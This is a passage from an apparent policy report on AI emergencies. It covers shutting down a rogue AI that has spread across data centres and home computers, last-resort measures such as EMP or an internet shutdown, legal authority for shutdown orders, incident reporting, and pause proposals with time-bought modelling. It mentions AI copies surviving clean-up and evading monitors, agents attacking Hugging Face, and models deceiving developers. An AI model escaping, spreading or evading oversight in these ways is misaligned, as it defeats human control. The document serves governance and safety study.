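| Shutting it down | The operator stops the model or cuts the power | Each operator does the same, under its own country's laws | No method known to work |
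| Stopping its spread | Disconnect the site | Disconnect every site at about the same time | Identity checks and security repairs across the internet |
| Main remaining danger | A copy of the weights elsewhere | One site that keeps running | Copies that survive the clean-up |

Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the system stays inside data centres. If it runs in only one, a single company can carry out nearly all of the shutdown, and a court or ministry knows whom to address if the company refuses.

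When copies of an AI system run in several countries, shutting down each copy is no harder, but someone has to persuade each government to act. Suppose the system is running in five countries and each government has a 90% chance of acting within a day. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five act in time is only 59%. With ten countries, it is 35%. One remaining site may be enough for the system to start spreading again. Governments could improve these odds by agreeing in advance whom to call and what proof to send.

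Ordinary computers are a different problem because no single operator controls them. Suppose a system has copies on 100,000 personal computers and responders remove 99% of the copies. A data centre operator who had stopped 99% of the machines could unplug the rest, but here the remaining 1,000 copies are in unknown places. If their number doubles every week, there will be more than 100,000 again within seven weeks.

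Stopping the spread then matters as much as removing copies. If responders remove 20% of the copies each week but the survivors add 30%, the total grows by about 4% a week. If security repairs cut the new copies to 10%, the total would shrink by 12% a week, but going from 100,000 copies to one would still take about 90 weeks. The real numbers could be much better or worse. Today's largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, so this case would probably involve a smaller and less capable model. Barnett and colleagues say it is unclear whether shutting down a system this widespread is technically feasible.

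### Last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines what the United States could do in the worst version of the third case. The study, also for RAND, assumes that a rogue AI has spread or will soon spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. It considers only measures that might have a global effect and the US might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

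One such measure is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment this would destroy. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the strength of the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better protected buildings. Power grids are more exposed, so people might lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight the AI while some of its computers kept working. The detonations would also look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons.

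Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes by which data reaches them. This might make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but the US would need control of almost all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The US could disable the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the US and the rest are in allied countries, so this may be the most practical of the three. Most lookups would fail after about a day, because computers elsewhere keep temporary copies of the directory.
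- Crews could disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic, along with undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 such exchanges and more than 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but would slow the internet without stopping it.

Vermeer doubts that the first two would stop a sufficiently capable AI. Even if they did, a shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached, and organise that work without the internet, while payments, emergency services and industrial controls were failing.

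The study also looks at specialised AI tools that would spread themselves from computer to computer. One type would use up the computing power the rogue system needs, and another would find and delete the system. These tools would do less damage than a nuclear detonation, but they do not exist, and their makers might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that preventing such a spread is therefore the top priority. If authorities know which data centres to target, cutting power to them would do far less harm than the last resorts. In the previous section's model, the last resorts have an enormous cost, C, and nobody can estimate r, the share of the danger they would remove, without trying them. A government could justify them only if it were nearly certain of the danger and had no other options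 left. The hours before a system leaves its first data centre are therefore by far the most valuable time to act, and whoever acts then will need the legal power to do so.

### Who could order a shutdown

The United States has no law designed for this purpose. A supporter of the Kill Switch Act, in a statement from Rep. Lieu's office, notes that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. The closest thing to a precedent is the order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says it was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Earlier controls had mostly covered chips and other computing hardware.

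The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that immediately required it to have a licence for a particular export. The department can send such a letter without publishing a draft or inviting comments, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic complied within hours, and this speed would be valuable in an emergency. But the order covered only foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut the model down for everyone only because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. A company that checked nationality could have obeyed the same order while keeping the model running for Americans, and such a partial shutdown would be useless against a rogue system.

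The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The department could reply that rivals train models on such answers (distillation), but its rules had earlier excluded "theoretical or potential access" from the meaning of release. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been needed if existing rules already covered it. One company sued on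 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

Other emergency powers do not fit much better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury has used it to stop Americans providing certain cloud services to Russia. However, the Act does not allow controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Harvard Law Review considers the Act an even weaker legal basis than export controls. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or a threat of war, but no president has used this power on the internet.

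The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, gives the president broad authority to direct private industry for national defence. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes how presidents of both parties have turned it into a general tool for intervening in the economy. President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the Act's powers of compulsion were meant for steel mills and tank factories and fit a dispute over AI safeguards awkwardly. Making a company fill the army's orders first is also quite different from making it stop production. Congress most recently extended the Act through September 2026, so any later use depends on another renewal.

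The Kill Switch Act would replace this improvisation with a procedure. The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determine that a serious incident had occurred, and order a proportionate response. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The main weakness is that the Secretary could not issue an order until an incident had occurred, though the most useful time to act may be just before one.

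Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined process, partly because the June order rested on disputed facts. The government said a trusted partner had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Without an agreed standard, it was hard to tell an emergency from a quarrel between the administration and a company it had already tried to blacklist. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive had himself called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models two days before the order.

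The European Union has a more direct power, at least on paper. Its AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This would take the model away from European customers but would not stop the provider from running it on servers elsewhere.

### What governments would know, and when

These powers are of little use if the government doesn't know about the danger. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined the US government's readiness for three scenarios, in which an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, or users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. At the time, Biden's order required developers to report regularly to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the main federal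 source of early information. The administration's White House Accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary audits instead. Representative Moran, who introduced the Kill Switch Act with Lieu, has also proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act that would require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

California and the EU already impose reporting duties on AI developers. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports.

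| Rule | Event | Deadline | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The EU's AI Office |
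| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of model weights | 5 days | The EU's AI Office |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Serious incident as the bill defines it | 15 days | The Department of Homeland Security |

The longer deadlines help officials learn from an incident but not respond to it, since an incident may last only days, as the attack on Hugging Face did (about two). California's definition is also narrow, since loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An incident like the Hugging Face attack would have to qualify under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers.

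China has a general emergency system that could be extended to AI. Its four phases are prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Officials use the same phases for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. They rank emergencies in four levels of severity, and the central government takes charge of the worst. In February 2025 China revised its National Emergency Response Plan and added AI security to the risks it covers. For AI, prevention would include testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and the warning phase would need agreed warning signs. In late 2025 the detailed procedures for these two phases were still being developed.

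This gives China an established chain of command, which the US lacks for AI emergencies. But the system normally puts local governments in charge at first, and it is unclear which one is responsible for a model running in several provinces. The missing thresholds are a problem in both countries. China's severity levels are based largely on casualties and damage, which a rogue system might not cause until it had spread.

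Neither the United States nor China could manage the second of the three cases alone, and in September 2026 they took a first step towards managing it together. Officials meeting in New York discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite mistrust and American accusations that China steals AI technology. After President Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

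The announcements did not specify what counts as an incident, who would answer a call or how quickly, or whether either side has a duty to make one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, and argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The channel could still save time. An American official who traced a rogue system to a Chinese data centre would have a recognised way to pass on the address, and could also warn Beijing that an attack from American servers was not the work of the US government. But Chinese officials would have to believe the message, and the announcements give neither side a way to check.

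### When the danger counts as contained

Responders can end the emergency only when they know everywhere the system ran and that every copy has stopped. They also need to know whether anyone took the weights, since a stolen copy could start the emergency again. Finally, they need to understand how the system escaped control and be sure they have closed that route. Someone other than the developer should check these findings, as the Kill Switch Act would require for the shutdown itself.

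A month without alarms after a shutdown is weak evidence that no copy of the AI survives until someone has measured how well the monitoring works. If there is a 50% chance that a copy survives the shutdown, and monitors have a 10% chance of noticing a surviving copy each day, the chance that one survives falls to about 4% after 30 days without a detection. If the monitors have only a 1% chance of noticing it each day, the chance is still about 43%. In Anthropic's simulations, half of the attacks never set off an alarm.

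Even perfect answers to these questions concern only one system. Other developers may use similar training methods and run similar tests, so their models may have the same fault. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of a serious incident in the coming year, the chance of at least one incident is about 40%. If one developer removes its risk completely, that chance falls only to 37%. Fixing one system may also do harm if officials take it as a sign that the problem is over.

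Both emergencies of summer 2026 ended with repairs limited to the company involved. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for barely a day after testing resumed. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department lifted its controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. According to Anthropic, other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. If the danger was as grave as officials said, they addressed it at only one company.

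To find out whether other developers' models share a fault, investigators have to examine those models and repeat the conditions under which the first model failed. METR's team had six days at OpenAI to study a single incident. A proper comparison across the industry could take months, during which developers will train more capable models with the same methods unless someone stops them.

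## The short-term pause

A short-term pause would give investigators time to look for the same fault in other companies' models, and developers time to secure their existing models. Proposals for such a pause differ widely in which activities would stop, who would stop them and what would allow them to restart.

Developers could stop large training runs, post-training, the use of AI models in their own research, or public releases. Stopping one may have little effect on the others. A company that releases nothing can keep building better models for its own use, and one that stops using AI in its research still has its human researchers and all their computers.

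A pause can end on a fixed date, when developers meet a standard, or when an authority gives permission. A fixed date is easy to check, but the pause then ends even if nobody has used the time well. A standard makes the end depend on results, but someone has to judge whether developers have met it, and the pause becomes a long-term moratorium if none of them can.

### From the 2023 letter to the measures of 2026

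In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Even some supporters of a moratorium thought companies could pretend to pause voluntarily while carrying on as before and releasing their products slightly later.

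Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now advocates a slowdown but still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argues that nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment (how far a model pursues the goals its developers intend) to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

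On 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. No incident prompted the decision. One reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pre-training one generation of models and would use the time and chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders cannot rule that out, though another reader expected an employee to expose the announcement if it were false.

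Unlike the delay, which affects one training run, a waiting period would apply to every new frontier model and restrict what the developer may do with it after training. In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that includes such a period among its speed limits. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The company could still sell the model during the wait, so the public could encounter it before it began helping to build its successor. Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days.

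The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, would go further. Its August 2026 paper *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a version of the waiting period in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. It also proposes that the government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to spare auditors from deciding which research counts as safety work, since a company gains little from improving its models if its competitors can read how it did so.

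If the customers' share rises to 100%, the rule becomes a pause. Companies could not train frontier models or run experiments, but they would keep their revenue. They could prepare by generating training data before the rule took effect, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

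A milder version of the pause is to cap research compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable, 19% on customers and 4% on other research, such as safety. They discuss capping the share spent on capabilities at 15%.

| Proposal | What stops | Who stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
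| 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All developers | At least six months, for agreeing on safety rules |
| Anthropic's delay | Pre-training of its next model | Anthropic | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Frontier companies, if it becomes law | 60 to 90 days for each model |
| Research compute cap | Capabilities research beyond a set share of compute | Companies under the rule | No set end |
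| All compute to customers | Training and experiments | US companies at first | Rules for resuming training |

The California bill SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a cap with a waiting period. State senator Josh Becker introduced it in December 2026, and both measures would begin in April 2027. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of its co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. They think that, quite optimistically, it could gain about a year. But the bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations, which they consider a large loophole. Algorithms may already have improved enough for a new model below that limit to outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. If so, a company could do its research with small new models and barely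 slow down. Independent checks on compute use would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

Such loopholes are a general problem with limits on inputs. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers these limits fairly easy to game, and would combine them with safety standards that a company must meet before continuing and with direct limits on how fast capabilities may advance. Preparing these methods matters even to people who dislike them. Leicht expects that if nothing better is ready, frightened politicians will use blunter methods, such as shutting down a laboratory or two.

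### How much time the measures buy

Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The estimates come from the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI development speeds up further AI development.

In the simulation, a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Research raises that efficiency, and it requires chips for experiments and the labour of human and AI researchers. Each improvement is harder to find than the one before, but better AI systems contribute more labour. The modellers do not know how strong these effects are, so they run the simulation with many combinations of values and report the median.

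Research continues while Anthropic's training run is delayed. If that research makes training ten times more efficient each year, efficiency rises by about 30% in six weeks, so a run that starts six weeks late on the same chips produces a better model than the company had planned. In the meantime, Anthropic can use those chips for experiments and post-training. The next model comes later, but the company loses little progress towards the one after it. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

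The six weeks could still help security, because the new weights will be harder to steal if Anthropic finishes its security improvements before training starts. But researchers who need more time before anyone builds dangerous systems have gained only a few days.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses the term "software overhang" for the unused improvements a company accumulates when it postpones training without slowing research. The company applies them all at once when training resumes, so a pause on large runs alone can produce a short delay followed by a sudden jump in capabilities. Rivals might also steal the improvements before training resumes.

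Waiting periods weaken the feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research. If three months of progress makes research 10% faster, researchers who have to use three-month-old models work about 9% more slowly. If three months of progress doubles their speed, the same restriction halves it. A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI contributes modestly to research, and a larger effect when development accelerates. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research therefore have little reason to oppose one.

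| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also medians from Lifland's December modelling, and those for the longer wait depend on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

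A strict cap on compute does much more in the short run. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, by a year. A simple equation shows why. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

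software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If the company in Larsen and Dean's illustration cut the share of its compute used for research from 64% to 15%, it would keep 23% of its research compute. With labour unchanged, software progress would fall to about 52% of its earlier rate. The full slowdown would be larger, because the company's AI researchers also run on its research chips and its training runs would have to shrink. In simulations with the AI Futures Model, a company that lost 90% of its research compute progressed about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

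How well waiting periods work compared with caps on compute depends on why AI development has accelerated. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive also has a reason to buy them more chips. If Tadepalli is right, compute caused more of the acceleration than METR guessed, and a cap would remove more of it.

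All these estimates are uncertain. In February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* criticised the AI Futures Model for having 33 adjustable quantities, compared with eight in METR's alternative. Changing one of the 33 could move the predicted date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. An estimated delay is the difference between the dates from two runs of the same simulation, so some errors in the dates cancel out, but errors about what drives progress do not. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. This holds only if better software cannot set off a runaway acceleration by itself, the possibility that most worries the AI Futures Project.

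The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the number of days. Postponing one training run gains the least time because nearly everything else continues.

The value of a short pause also depends on how much time would remain without it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A two-month delay adds a fifth to the time available for preparation if this is ten months away, but less than 2% if it is ten years away.

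### Spending the lead

How long American developers can pause on their own depends on their lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimates that lead at about four to eight months. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times China's computing power.

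Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese developers, who keep to their usual speed whatever the Americans do. A three-month stop reduces the lead to six months. A year at half speed reduces it to three, because the Americans make six months of progress while the Chinese make twelve. A nine-month stop uses up the lead.

But China's progress depends partly on America's. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would then take about a year to catch up. If the American lead is six months, the middle of the group's range, this implies that Chinese progress would fall to half its usual speed.

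The example can take this into account. Let L be the lead, in months of progress at normal speed, and t the length of the slowdown in months. Let s be the leader's speed as a share of normal, and d the share of the rival's speed that depends on the leader's. The rival then moves at a speed of 1 − d + ds, and

lead left = L − t × (1 − s) × (1 − d)

| What the leader does | Lead left if the rival is independent (d = 0) | Lead left if half its speed depends on the leader (d = 0.5) |
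|---|---|---|
| Stops for three months | 6 months | 7.5 months |
| Works at half speed for a year | 3 months | 6 months |
| Stops for a year | None; the rival leads by 3 months | 3 months |

The last column is probably too optimistic about long stops. As the rival approaches the leader's level, it has less left to copy, so d falls and the leader loses the remaining months of its lead faster.

Theft could make the calculation irrelevant, because if China can steal the weights of the best American model, it is behind only by the time the theft takes. The AI Futures Project and Parrack both doubt that American companies can protect their models from a determined state. Companies that slowed their research while improving security might therefore keep a larger lead than they would by racing. This is one reason to spend the first months of any pause on security. Another is that security takes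 less scientific insight than alignment.

Parrack adds that the US could recover lost ground. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that rate, American developers that had given up their whole lead could regain a nine-month lead in ten months. This reply is weaker if China pools its chips while American companies compete with one another, or if export controls on chips fail, and Parrack considers both possibilities.

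Developers that race also lose time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, according to Parrack. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, the time saved offsets part of the slowdown. This argument applies less well to a complete stop, which would have to prevent very damaging accidents to make up for a year of lost work.

### Alone first, or together

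A domestic pause has the advantage that one government can order it. The AI Futures Project thinks the US could require its companies to slow down with almost no further preparation, although preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. China might follow for its own safety. If it did not, the US could end the pause before losing its lead, and would have learned how to run one.

The main drawback of a domestic pause is that it can last only about a year. That would have been long enough to negotiate the conventions that followed Chernobyl, but far too short for the pandemic treaty. American negotiators would also face a deadline that their Chinese counterparts knew about. If China believed the US would resume development anyway, it could use the year to catch up without signing an agreement.

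A simultaneous pause would end the race between the two countries and could last for years. It is harder to start because both governments have to agree on the terms and on who checks compliance. Without verification methods already in place, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips, since neither could tell whether the other's chips were serving customers or training a new model. A pause within one country could rely on auditors inside companies and harsh penalties for lying.

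If the US government expected a deal within months, pausing first would protect against whatever its own companies might build during the talks. A long domestic pause with no prospect of a deal would mostly give other countries the lead. The US could also pause alone for a few months and offer to continue if China joins.

Stopping first might make the offer more believable. When Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown or pause in June 2026, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing. The company had reportedly filed to go public only days before, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Readers in Shanghai could easily see the call as a commercial manoeuvre. It is harder to accuse a company or country of this when it gives up some of its own lead.

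### Antitrust law

Even leaving China aside, American companies face a legal obstacle to pausing together. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, but he warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by the leading AI companies not to train better models for six months would be an agreement not to compete on the quality of their products. Good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs, but the court refused to accept that competition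 itself was dangerous.

The law leaves several other routes open. A company can stop on its own, as Anthropic did with its training run. Competitors can jointly ask the government for a rule, and obeying a government order is different from making a private agreement. Congress could also pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the president approve certain voluntary agreements between companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this provision during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies, but nobody has tested whether it would cover an agreement to produce less.

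Public reports on compute could reduce the need for an agreement. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and have independent auditors check the figures. A company that saw a rival slow down could then decide on its own to do the same. Competitors are generally allowed to respond to one another's public conduct, as long as they have not agreed to do so. But such a pause would be fragile, because each company would remain free to speed up again.

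Antitrust law is thus mainly an obstacle to a pause that companies agree on among themselves, which is also the kind they could arrange fastest. It would hardly affect a pause ordered by Congress. If companies want the option of stopping together in an emergency, they need the government's permission beforehand.

### Accumulated chips and wasted time

Even a global pause could lead to a dangerous restart. Factories would keep making chips, so the first training run after the pause could be far larger than the last one before it. If available compute doubles and software efficiency triples each year, the first run after a two-year pause could have 4 × 9 = 36 times the effective compute of the last one. Without a pause, developers would have reached that level through a series of intermediate models that people could study.

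AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* identifies two conditions for such a leap. The restriction must end suddenly, either because governments lift it or someone evades it, and developers must be able to catch up to roughly where they would have been without it.

Governments can try to prevent the first by relaxing the limits in steps. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise over time at an adjustable rate, instead of an absolute pause. The second may fail if developers need to build and study each generation before they can design the next. Limits on research also help, because software accounts for more of the leap than chips do in the example above. If software had not improved, the first run would have had only four times the effective compute.

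Gradual relaxation works only while someone still controls it. An international agreement could collapse in a week, and the AI Futures Project compares the unused chips to dry tinder. The danger grows with the length of the pause, so it is a stronger objection to a moratorium than to a six-month stop. Keeping the pause affordable can also add to the danger. If companies can devote all their chips to customers, they can use the revenue to buy more, which increases the stock that could later go into training.

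Other critics think developers would waste the time. Nobody knows exactly when extra months would be most valuable, and a pause that comes too early stops development while the models are still poor subjects for study. It may even leave less time later, if developers partly catch up after it ends. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position.

Amodei thinks this objection held in 2023 but not in 2026, because today's models can deceive, cheat and attack other computers, which lets researchers study the behaviour they need to prevent. The AI Futures Project agrees that time becomes more valuable as models improve, and admits that most of the time gained from a constant cap on compute comes too early, while models are relatively weak. It still argues against waiting, because governments may change their minds or recognise the right moment only after it has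 passed. Starting early also gives officials practice.

Whether extra time reduces the danger depends on how people use it, and the evidence on this is mostly theoretical. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the model, if development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts that chance to 51%; if the chance at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Neither result requires any delay in capabilities. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one more percentage point.

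Someone who opposes a pause could cite this as a reason to require more safety research without slowing development. However, Gan limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so the comparison excludes a pause of several years. The figures also assume a rate at which compute improves safety, which nobody has measured. They do support a modest criticism of the 2023 letter's approach, which is that stopping work without funding safety research may miss most of the benefit.

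### Slowing down or stopping now

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps to build its successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents may do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

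Even so, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology could cure diseases and reduce poverty, and that people can make the risk very small if they build it carefully and govern it well. He also says Anthropic can influence its rivals by competing with them, because they copy safety practices that help it recruit staff. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

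In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Amodei asserts the claim about very small risks without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Mowshowitz also agrees with Amodei that the US is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

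The measures also fall short of Amodei's aim. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimates, the recommended waiting period would add only about two months. A regulator could lengthen the wait, and Amodei's other proposals might add some time. But a domestic US rule would probably have to be as severe as Larsen and Dean's 15% cap to add a year.

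The AI Futures Project wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. It does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. Making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an agreement between the two countries. An immediate pause would allow time to negotiate one and would also show that the US was serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

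This is a firmer position than the group held in August, when some of its members thought immediate, aggressive limits would be clearly good and others expected them to be neutral or only slightly helpful. In November, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration led its forecasters to expect fully automated AI research much sooner. The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion that month. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

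An illustration from August shows why the AI Futures Project does not consider a domestic slowdown sufficient. The illustration assumes a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, which strict limits on risk could reduce to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. These are example numbers, but anyone who believed something like them would think the slowdown well worth having but far from sufficient.

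Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two of alignment work is enough, American companies could get much of that time without losing their lead over China by accepting a strict cap on research compute. If it takes ten years, no domestic measure can provide enough time, and an American pause would mainly be useful for getting China to agree to a deal before the lead runs out.

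## What earlier moratoria show

Scientists and governments have stopped risky work before, usually expecting the pause to be short. Molecular biologists put off some genetic experiments in 1974 and later resumed most of them under safety rules. Influenza researchers paused work on a bird flu virus in 2012 and ended the pause a year later. The US government stopped funding similar research in 2014, started again in 2017 and banned the funding in 2026. Three nuclear powers stopped testing weapons in 1958, resumed in 1961 and agreed on a partial ban in 1963.

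### Recombinant DNA

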